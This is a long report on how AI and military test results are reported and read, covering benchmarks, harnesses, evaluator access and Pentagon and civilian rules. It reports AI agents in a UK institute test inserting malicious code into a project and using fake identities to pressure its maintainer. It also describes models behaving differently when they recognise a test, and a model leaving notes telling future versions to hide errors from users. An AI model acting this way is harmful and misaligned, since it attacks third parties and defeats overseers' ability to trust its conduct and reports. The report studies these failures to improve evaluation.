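A model can score much lower when it has to be right every time than when it has to be right once. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on consistency, with 92.4%.

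Some of this drop comes from requiring several successes in a row, since a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try gets four in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The gap was far larger for weaker models. One scored above 98% on a measure that gives credit for occasional success, but only 18.6% when it had to succeed consistently.

Which score to report depends on how the system will be used. A person who checks each answer and can ask again may care most about the single-try score, but an agent that acts on its answers unsupervised needs to be consistent.

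Neither score measures how often these models make mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests for discovering faults from tests for measuring reliability for particular users. A test that closely resembles those users' work may uncover fewer new faults but give better evidence of how reliable the model will be for them. Humanity's First Exam is better suited to finding faults. It also consists of single questions answered without tools, so it tests models rather than agents.

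Agents' results also vary between runs. If an agent succeeds in 14 of 20 runs, its success rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so testers could not confidently tell it apart from one that succeeds 80% of the time. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent methods for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs, so a reader who saw only the averages could have mistaken chance variation for a real improvement.

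### How the test setup changes the score

Testers connect a model to its task through software called a harness, which passes it information, carries out its actions and determines how much it can remember. The harness has strongly affected results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The benchmark gives a model a series of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal.

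| OpenAI model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains the first row. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so it had to start over at every move. OpenAI reran the test with settings that kept the reasoning and summarized older material. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the standard harness, and above it with OpenAI's settings.

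ARC Prize recorded scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that its standard harness let the model keep notes and that the test cost $26,000. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, according to EconoTimes in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% depended on a special setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup.

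High scores like Astra's needed both a strong model and a harness that let the model use what it had learned. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the harness alone, since GPT-5.6 Sol also had a helpful setup and reached only 38.3%.

Which score is more useful depends on the reader. Someone comparing models from several companies needs a common setup, although that setup may suit one company's model better than another's. A headquarters that plans to use OpenAI's model with OpenAI's memory settings will learn more from a test with those settings. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts different general-purpose settings if companies report the settings and the cost, but rules out harnesses made specially for the benchmark. By that standard, a report that gives only "100% on ARC-AGI-3" is inadequate, even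 though the score is real.

### When a model recognizes a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that agents in one of its tests had attacked real people and organizations. It had given the agents a hacking challenge with internet access and turned off the filters against cyber misuse. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code.

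The headline result could be that models misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, but that figure combines the results of different models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* (2026) quotes the institute as attributing 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so it misbehaved in at most two of the 10 runs and Mythos 5 in at least eight. If the institute divided the runs equally among the models, each had about 17, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in nearly half of its runs.

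Customers should not expect that rate either. According to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither company sells its model in the configuration the institute tested. Testers commonly switch off the filters to see what the model does without them. A report has to state that the filters were off, or readers will mistake the result for a forecast of ordinary use.

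The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, but when asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. A test report based only on those answers would have been misleadingly reassuring.

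Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may be safer, or they may only be better at recognizing tests. Suppose an agent recognizes the test in 60 of 100 runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 4 of the other 40. Its overall attack rate is 4%, but its rate when it doesn't recognize the test is 10%. Now suppose a newer version recognizes the test in 90 runs and attacks in 1 of the other 10. The overall rate has fallen to 1%, but the rate when the agent doesn't recognize the test is still 10%.

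UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, found earlier that models may behave differently when they detect a test. Testers can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but a model may also detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

An agent could also behave worse if it believes it is only being tested, because it has less reason to hold back when it thinks its targets are imaginary. Anthropic describes four incidents in its own hacking tests in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. That belief probably doesn't fully explain how Mythos 5 behaved, because telling it that the target was real made no difference, though it may not have believed this.

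### What developers disclose

Buyers of most agents cannot look up such test conditions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. Only four of the 30 (13%) had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

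For some of the other 26 agents, a buyer may find a system card for the underlying model, which is the developer's long report on that model's capabilities and risks. But a card for the model alone doesn't cover the framework around a group of agents, and Richard and colleagues cite research showing that this framework can affect the agents' performance about as much as the choice of model does. The index covers agents from 2025, so developers may have published more since, and some may have run tests that they didn't publish.

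Developers also choose which results to feature. EconoTimes points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, it gave no result for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. But developers do publish embarrassing findings. OpenAI disclosed that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes advising future versions to hide their errors from users.

A long and candid report can still lack a sound argument. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that section with access to some unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true. A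 reader without METR's access and expertise would have had trouble spotting the weakness in the argument.

### Who decides what outside evaluators publish

Outside evaluators can check developers' reports only if the developers give them access. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to have evaluators work inside their companies, though on different terms.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR (October) | OpenAI's terms for four assessors (November) |
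|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff get company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams | Each group gets material for an agreed assessment over a limited period |
| Contact with employees | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Restricted, in Apollo's case to employees OpenAI has approved |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material outside the agreed scope, and the company's internal Slack messages |
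| Redaction | Only in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) adds that METR may publicly question a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

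OpenAI's assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, publish independently, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) allows the company to redact confidential information and request delays. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions. So readers should at least learn that something is missing. Mowshowitz says Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

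Another rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions, for example, that a team repeated a failed test until the model passed, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumor and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that an outsider is least likely to find in the files.

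In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the company has not kept this promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. METR's first assignment at OpenAI is also narrower than METR had proposed. It covers misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

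The developers have serious reasons for withholding detail. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information would help people who want to misuse AI, and that facts about computing power and training are commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It withholds its model architecture even from METR because evaluators may also work for its competitors, Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI cites security, intellectual property and technical feasibility.

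These reasons resemble the Army's for classifying the Sergeant York's weaknesses, and they create a similar problem. How a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of how the model will behave, so a legitimate redaction can remove what a reader needs to check the conclusion. Congress gives the Pentagon test office its access and its duty to report, while METR and the other evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine, and those companies choose their evaluators.

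## What must reports contain under current rules and standards?

The Pentagon's binding rules require a test report to describe the test conditions and limitations. The plan that testers write beforehand must state the sample size and, where appropriate, the statistical confidence the test can provide, but the paragraphs on reports mention neither. Some civilian standards have stricter statistical requirements, but organizations follow them by choice.

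### The manual for AI and autonomous systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that people have labeled, such as pictures marked "launcher" or "truck". It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced AI until test procedures for them mature.

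An agent built on a large language model therefore falls outside the manual. The Pentagon's general rules for operational testing still apply if it buys the agent as a military system, but the manual's extra requirements for AI do not. The exclusion leaves the newest systems with the fewest specific rules, though it makes sense if nobody yet knows how to test such systems well, which is what Richard and colleagues' findings suggest.

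The manual's strongest safeguard is a set of test data that developers never see. Developers train the model on one dataset and tune it on a second. They share a third with the testers so that both groups evaluate the finished model consistently. The testers keep a fourth, the independent test dataset, to themselves. It must not share any examples with the other three, and it must include situations that differ from the training data.

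Suppose the manufacturer of the launcher-hunting drone knew which 100 snow images the testers would use. It could train the software until it got 95 of them right, partly by memorizing particular snowbanks, but the drone might still get only half of all other snow images right. The 95% score would then greatly overstate the drone's accuracy in snow. Withholding the test images from the manufacturer prevents this, but a test on withheld desert images still wouldn't show how well the drone works in the Arctic. The manual suggests that testers also measure how closely the test data match the environment where the system will operate.

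A "trusted agent" helps the testers choose and protect the test data. The program manager appoints this agent in conjunction with the testers. This is practical because the program office knows the data well, but it gives the program some indirect influence over a dataset that is meant to be independent.

The manual also requires a model card and a data card. By definition, a model card should give results for various relevant conditions, so it would show the drone's 50% accuracy in snow. A data card explains where the training data came from, how people labeled it and which choices affect the model's performance. A data card for Project Maven could have shown officers that most of the project's training images came from deserts.

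Both cards belong in the test strategy, the document that sets out a program's testing, and the manual does not require them in the report. The strategy is written before the tests, so the first version of a model card cannot contain their results. The program must update the strategy before later decisions and could update the card then. But a buyer or commander who receives only the report may never see either card.

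The manual's paragraph on reporting is a single sentence. It tells testers to follow two other documents, Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.96.

### What the reporting paragraphs require

In Instruction 5000.98, which covers operational and live-fire testing of all military systems, the Department of Defense requires reports to include the test conditions, the data and how testers collected it, the test's limitations, any simulation results, the evaluation, and actionable recommendations. A report on the air defense trials would break this rule if it didn't mention the lack of jamming.

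The paragraph does not mention the sample size, a confidence bound or the version of the system. A careful tester might include them under "data" or "test conditions". But a tester could write that the drone completed every flight in clear weather and snow, add that snow flights were limited, and plausibly claim to have met the requirement. Readers would not know that there were only three snow flights, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

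The same instruction requires testers to use appropriate statistical methods when they analyze the results and assess the risks to troops. A competent analyst will therefore usually have calculated a confidence bound, but the reporting paragraph doesn't require the analyst to report it.

For programs on its oversight list, the Pentagon test office must evaluate both the weapon and the adequacy of the test. A drone can perform well in a test that was too small or too easy to support a decision, and a reader who sees only "effective" would not know this. However, the reporting paragraph sets no threshold for adequacy, so readers depend on the office's judgment and on the office having enough staff to make it.

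Testers may also combine several test events in one report. That saves readers time, but it makes it easier to average results from different conditions or software versions.

The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.96* (2024) applies to software. Its reporting paragraph, nearly as short as the AI manual's, says testers should streamline their reports to keep pace with software releases. They can use data dashboards and combine many automated tests in one report. The paragraph adds nothing about limitations or uncertainty.

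Reports are kept brief for a good reason: if a new version comes out every month, a report that takes three months describes software that nobody uses anymore. But if a system passes 990 of 1,000 automated checks, and all ten failures affect the button that stops a launch, a streamlined report could give the result as 99%. Similarly, the Sergeant York met 87% of its specifications but failed the ones that mattered. To prevent this, the software manual's analysis rules require evaluators to determine how defects affect the mission, but as with statistics, its reporting rules are less strict.

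### What testers have to record elsewhere

Before testing starts, the program has to write down most of the details missing from the list for reports. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires the test strategy to describe, for each event:

- the configuration of the system under test
- any operators who will take part
- the environment and the threats
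- the length of the test or the number of runs
- the sample size and, where appropriate, measures such as power and confidence

Power is the chance that a test will reveal a problem of a given size. If a drone fails on one flight in twenty, a 30-flight test has a 79% chance of exposing at least one failure. The strategy must also cover the test's limitations and risks, with numbers where possible.

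A reader with both documents could work out much of what the report omits, but the plan may have changed during testing. Suppose a storm cancels 12 of the drone's 30 planned flights, and the remaining 18 go well. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or 15%, instead of the 9.5% that 30 clean flights would have supported. Under Instruction 5000.98, such a change needs the test office's approval, which the office may have good reasons to give. A reader who took the sample size from the original plan would still overestimate the evidence.

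The instruction contains other protections against missing trials. If testers lose required data, the test is incomplete unless the test office waives the requirement. The person leading the test has to record and sign any revision to the plan, and the records that accompany the data have to note deviations from it. An investigator with these files could probably discover that testers had restarted a series after every failure, but a reader of the report might not, because the reporting paragraph doesn't mention abandoned or repeated trials. The instruction also says that testers and program managers "should" send their reports and data to the Pentagon's central technical library, which is weaker than the "will" it uses for most duties.

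For AI, the plan has to distinguish real from synthetic test data and state whether the model is still training during the test. Testers must document unexpected behavior. The program manager has to set criteria that trigger new tests and reports after fielding. Instruction 5000.98 gives two examples, the passage of time and a substantial change in the operating environment, such as a new mission.

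These triggers are the closest thing in the Pentagon's rules to an expiry date for test evidence. If they work, they could catch the agent at sea whose memory has filled with guesses about fishing boats. But the AI manual doesn't cover generative AI, so a program would have to apply the general instruction well. The triggers are also kept in the program's files, so an officer who finds a two-year-old report in a headquarters cannot tell from the report whether the evidence is still good.

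### What the guidebooks add

The Defense Department's guidebooks are more detailed but only advisory. The February 2025 guidebook on AI summarizes test frameworks from the department's digital and AI office. The frameworks cover the model, its integration with other equipment, its use by people and its performance in a mission. The office recommends keeping records throughout testing. At a minimum, these should describe the model's characteristics, its data sources, how developers prepared the data, the modeling techniques and the evaluation metrics.

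This minimum would help an engineer more than a commander. It covers how the model was built and scored, but does not specifically mention the conditions in which the model fails or the uncertainty in the score. The guidebook is more useful on the questions that officials should expect before an operational test. These are likely to include whether the system has behaved unexpectedly, where and why it did so, and whether small changes in conditions caused large changes in performance. A crew could learn a good deal from the answers about when to intervene.

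The guidebook also notes that standard contract language on "data" may not cover the data a company used to train its model, and language on "software" may not cover the model itself. If a program office signs a contract with these gaps, its testers may be unable to describe the test article or complete a data card, even if the manual requires it. Like the manual, the guidebook leaves generative AI for a later edition.

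The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends building assurance cases, quantifying risks and certifying systems task by task. Any of these would make it harder to overgeneralize from a narrow test result. But the guidebook states that it is not a directive, so a program can leave them out.

### What changed in 2026

The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, listed no major update to Instruction 5000.98 between December 2024 and June 2026, but it does not track the manuals. The Pentagon issued a binding manual in February, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), but it covers cyber testing during development.

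A larger change came from a strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, lists test and evaluation in the memo among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

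The board cannot waive the test office's report on a major program before full production, because federal law requires it. It could probably waive the Pentagon's own rules, which may include the requirements for the model card, the data card and the withheld test data. The memo does not name the manuals, so their requirements remain in place until somebody waives or changes them.

Hegseth argues that in a race with other countries, moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfect AI. This could be true of a planning tool that saves lives and rarely does harm. It is harder to accept for a weapon whose error rate nobody knows, because officials cannot compare the risk of delay with a risk they have not measured.

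The memo also tells the department to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. A report on last year's model would then be out of date even if the testing was done correctly. Future funding decisions will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. People may use a system because it is convenient or their commander expects it, so usage is a poor substitute for a test result.

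The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defense act, requires the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 1, 2027. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation of how developers built each model, test procedures, and time periods for validating models. Those time periods could limit how long an assessment's results remain valid.

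The Pentagon then has until January 1, 2028, to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department and meets other conditions. A weapon with a few hundred trained operators would therefore not require assessment, however dangerous its errors. The law also does not specify what information an assessment must include for the system's users.

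GAO recommended 13 changes to Pentagon test policy in December 2025, and the department fully accepted seven. GAO wants testers to help shape acquisition strategies, users to give feedback throughout, and testing to become more iterative. These changes could produce better evidence, but they would not by themselves ensure that reports include confidence bounds.

### Britain and the civilian standards

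In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, its main rule on AI. The directive is binding within the ministry, covers AI from planning to retirement, and makes senior officials answerable for AI's ethical risks. It focuses more on how teams develop, check and oversee AI than on what a test report should contain.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about reports. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding but does not apply to AI used only for military purposes. Signatories that develop the most advanced models send the EU's AI Office a report before release. The report must explain how the company ran and scored its evaluations and include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each one. Officials can use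 these samples to check whether each evaluation measured what the company claims.

The company must also describe the conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. For the drone, a similar statement might be that the decision to field it assumes no more than 10% snow. A company normally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The public may see only a summary, so the code helps regulators more than customers.

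STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report the model version they tested, the active safeguards, the number of test questions, the uncertainty in the score, and what result would have changed their conclusion. The last item is useful because a developer who cannot name such a result may not have run a meaningful test. The items on versions and safeguards would also suit other tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenge.

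The US standards institute, NIST, published a draft guide to automated language-model tests in January 2026. The guide, which is advisory like STREAM, recommends that evaluators decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark and report statistical uncertainty with their scores.

### Fixed trials for robots

The oldest of these civilian standards is also the most exact about numbers. NIST and the standards body ASTM International developed test methods for response robots, which search collapsed buildings or inspect suspected bombs. A robot repeats a simple task, such as crossing a gap or climbing stairs, on apparatus that other laboratories can copy. The usual goal is to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot can meet this goal with no failures in 10 attempts, at most one in 20, or at most three in 30.

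These limits match the binomial formula. A robot that succeeds exactly 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of 10 successes in 10 attempts, a 7% chance of at most one failure in 20 and a 12% chance of at most three in 30. All three are below the 20% allowed at 80% confidence. Allowing one more failure in any series would raise its chance above 20%.

A buyer can compare two robots fairly because both had to meet the same standard on the same apparatus. If the manufacturer changes the robot's configuration, it has to repeat the tests. The results are precise but narrow, so a robot that reliably climbs a standard staircase may still get stuck on one covered in rubble and hoses. And 80% reliability may be acceptable for a robot that a firefighter can retrieve, but not for a weapon that fires without human approval.

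### The rules side by side

In the table, "binding" means the organization must comply unless an authority grants an exception. "Not named" means the reporting provisions do not list the item separately, though a tester may still include it.

| | Pentagon test report | Pentagon test plans and records | EU code's model report | Robot test methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test article | Not named | Binding: system configuration | Advisory: description of the model and its versions | Advisory: exact configuration |
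| Conditions | Binding: test conditions | Binding: operators, environment and threats | Advisory: how the company ran each evaluation | Advisory: standard apparatus |
| Sample size | Not named | Binding: planned sample size | Advisory: five sample outputs per evaluation, but no minimum number of trials | Advisory: typically 10, 20 or 30 attempts |
| Uncertainty | Not named | Binding where appropriate: power and confidence | Advisory: uncertainties about how people will use the model | Advisory: 80% confidence |
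| Failures | Not named | Binding for AI: unexpected behavior | Advisory: serious incidents, reported separately | Advisory: number of failed attempts |
| Limits | Binding: test limitations | Binding: limitations, with numbers where possible | Advisory: when the case for release would no longer hold | Advisory: result applies to the stated task |
| Evaluator's independence | Binding for overseen programs: separate test office report | Binding for AI: test data withheld from developers | Advisory: outside evaluators' reports, or reasons for having none | Advisory: a test administrator runs the trials |
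| Expiry | Not named | Binding for AI: triggers for new tests | Advisory: updates at least every six months for the most capable models | Advisory: new tests after a configuration change |

The Pentagon's rules fall short mostly on what reports must include. Programs must record the configuration, the sample size and the triggers for new tests, but no reporting paragraph requires testers to include them in the report. The reporting rules are weakest on failures, because even the rule on unexpected behavior does not cover ordinary failed trials or test series that testers abandoned and restarted.

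Like the test office's reports, the armed services' reports go to officials rather than crews. Instruction 5000.98 requires recommendations that support "user needs", but its reporting paragraph does not require anyone to give the crew a version they can use. The most detailed report required by the EU code also goes to a regulator.

The two sets of rules leave a gap for military uses of generative AI. The EU code, STREAM and NIST's draft were written largly with generative AI in mind, but none of them is binding on armed forces. The Pentagon's AI manual is binding on the armed services but doesn't cover generative AI.

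## What would an interpretable report look like?

An interpretable report would make a narrow claim about the system, give the results separately for each important condition, explain why the tests resemble real use, and state when the evidence expires. Pentagon programs already have to record much of this in their plans and files. Getting it to decision-makers in a form they can use is harder.

### Results by condition and by case

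*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The paper recommends that evaluators break results down by any feature that affects or might affect performance, and explain how they calculated any average. It also recommends that they publish the result for every test case, along with a description of the case.

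For the launcher-hunting drone, this would mean a table with 1,000 rows, one for each picture. Each row would give the weather, the type of vehicle, the drone's answer and the right answer. Readers could then ask questions that the testers never thought of. Suppose an analyst sorts the clear-weather rows by vehicle and finds that 5 of the 7 false alarms were fuel tankers, although only 50 of the 675 other vehicles were tankers:

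False alarms among tankers: 5 ÷ 50 = 10%

False alarms among everything else: 2 ÷ 625 = 0.3%

On a road with 10,000 vehicles, the army expected about 100 false alarms. If half the vehicles are tankers, it should expect about 515. The analyst also finds that 8 of the 11 launchers the drone missed were parked under trees.

Case-by-case results can also show that a system gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Burnell and colleagues mention software that was excellent at recognizing ships and horses, but partly by using the backgrounds and watermarks in the photographs. In another of their examples, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at detecting breast cancer, yet missed several cancers that all six found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists with the software, even though the individual cases suggest using both.

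Labeling all those cases takes time, and small groups produce false patterns. An analyst who compares 20 groups that don't differ has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the important features before the test where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons. The analyst found the tanker pattern by looking for patterns, so the army should photograph more tankers before relying on the 10% figure.

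Few researchers were publishing such detail when the article appeared. It cites a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Some researchers feared that others would find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up findings first. HELM, a benchmark for language models, was an early exception because its developers released the results for each test case.

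Reporting since 2023 seems to have moved only partway toward what the article recommends. Waymo's list of crashes and the sample outputs that the EU's voluntary code calls for are both steps in that direction, though the article may not have influenced either. In March 2025, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* still recommended that evaluators adopt measures that apply to real-world performance.

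### Building an assurance case

Even a perfect breakdown of test results describes only what happened in the test. An assurance case adds reasons to expect the same results in the field. Tate compares early machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. He recommends assurance cases, which safety and cybersecurity engineers already use routinely, as a way to find out how far a machine learning system can be relied on.

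An interpretable report would start with a specific claim, such as "In clear daylight, software version 4.2 finds at least 90% of launchers on open roads and wrongly flags no more than 2% of other vehicles." "The drone is 93% accurate" is a poor claim because it leaves out the version, place and use. Tate's definition of trustworthiness requires two more claims: that the drone will not do anything undesirable, such as crash, and that its operators will use it correctly.

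Next they list the evidence for each claim. The drone found 214 of 225 launchers, which supports a detection rate of at least 92% at 95% confidence. It wrongly flagged 7 of 675 other vehicles, which supports a false alarm rate of at most 1.9%. These results support the first claim, but the 30 clean flights only weakly support the second. The testers have no evidence for the claim about operators, because nobody watched a crew work with the drone for a week while most of its alarms turned out to be false. Testers who began with their data instead of the claims could easily have overlooked this gap.

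In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose a version of this method for the Pentagon, where several of them work. They want programs to gather evidence on safety, security, performance and law under one overall claim, because separate offices can each approve a system and still miss a danger. In their example, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but neither notices that an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by tampering with what its sensors detect. The framework leaves others to set the acceptable level of risk, so a program could follow every step and still accept too much risk.

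The authors then have to argue that the tests represent real use. For the drone, they might point out that the pictures came from the same camera, at the same height and over the same kind of road as the planned missions, and that the manufacturer never saw them. A reader can check or dispute each point. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells them to look for this kind of reasoning and not to insist on any particular diagram or terminology.

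The report's writers should also look for what engineers call defeaters, facts that would invalidate the argument. For example, an enemy might cover its launchers with nets, or the testers might have photographed only parked vehicles. The army can test some of these possibilities and deal with others by narrowing the claim, for instance to launchers without nets.

The assurance case should record any unresolved doubts, preferably in words. Some researchers would instead calculate a single figure for confidence in the whole argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Busy readers could also misunderstand a figure like "87% confidence that the drone is acceptable", just as they can misunderstand a headline test result.

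### An expiry condition and an owner

Evidence about a changing system goes out of date, as with the agent at sea, so a report needs to state what would invalidate it. ONR expects nuclear operators to state the period and assumptions for which a safety case holds, and to review the whole case at least every ten years unless they can justify a longer gap. Ten years would be far too long for a drone that gets new software every few months. Kapusta and colleagues recommend reassessing AI systems at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk.

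Richard and colleagues discuss reopening the approval of a team of AI agents whenever a new agent joins. They also describe a way to avoid retesting after every trivial update, taken from medical device regulation, in which the manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance on a limited range of changes that need no new approval. Under such an agreement, the drone's manufacturer might be free to redesign the menus but not to retrain the recognition software.

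An expiry date only works if somebody notices that it has passed and can stop people from using the system. ONR expects whoever is responsible for a safety case to understand its assumptions and limits, and to hand it over formally when someone else takes over. A formal handover matters in an army because officers change jobs often. The drone's owner should be a named officer with the authority to ground it, rather than a tester, who usually lacks that authority, or a program manager, who has reasons not to use it.

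### The drone's report, rewritten

The earlier example didn't specify which errors the drone made in snow. Suppose that 25 of the 100 snow pictures showed launchers. The drone raised an alarm for 12 of them (48%) and for 37 of the 75 other vehicles (49%). Because these rates are nearly equal, an alarm in snow doesn't help the operator tell a launcher from another vehicle.

The whole finding fits on a page:

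| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Main finding | In clear daylight, the drone can help an operator find launchers if the operator checks every alarm. Its alarms are useless in snow. The tests do not support letting it attack by itself. |
| System tested | The drone with software version 4.2 |
| Clear weather | Found 214 of 225 launchers (95%; at least 92% at 95% confidence). Wrongly flagged 7 of 675 other vehicles (1%; at most 1.9%). |
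| Snow | Found 12 of 25 launchers. Wrongly flagged 37 of 75 other vehicles. |
| On a real road | With 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles in clear weather, expect about 109 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real. |
| Flights | No crash or straying in 30 flights, 3 of them in snow. The true failure rate could still be 9.5%, or more if flights on the same day tend to fail together. |
| Why the results should carry over | Same camera, height and type of road as the planned missions. The manufacturer never saw the test pictures. |
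| What could overturn them | Camouflage nets, decoys or a new type of launcher |
| Not tested | Night, jamming, and whether operators keep checking when most alarms are false |
| Expires | In 12 months, or earlier if a retest trigger occurs |
| Owner | The officer in charge of drones at army headquarters, with name and telephone number |

The 93.2% is missing because none of these decisions depends on it.

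### One set of evidence for three readers

Tate argues that different readers need different arguments, but writers who tailor a report to its readers can slip into telling each of them whatever will win them over. In one of his examples, American Airlines put the Boeing 737 Max back into service and publicized that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This information may well have reassured passengers, but regulators had no use for it. One safeguard is to derive every version of the report from the same results.

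In the table, each column is one reader's version of the drone report, and each row starts from one piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Commander | Buyer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 of 225 launchers found in clear weather | A road without alarms may still have a launcher on it. | The drone meets a 90% requirement in clear weather. | Look for launchers the drone has missed, especially under trees. |
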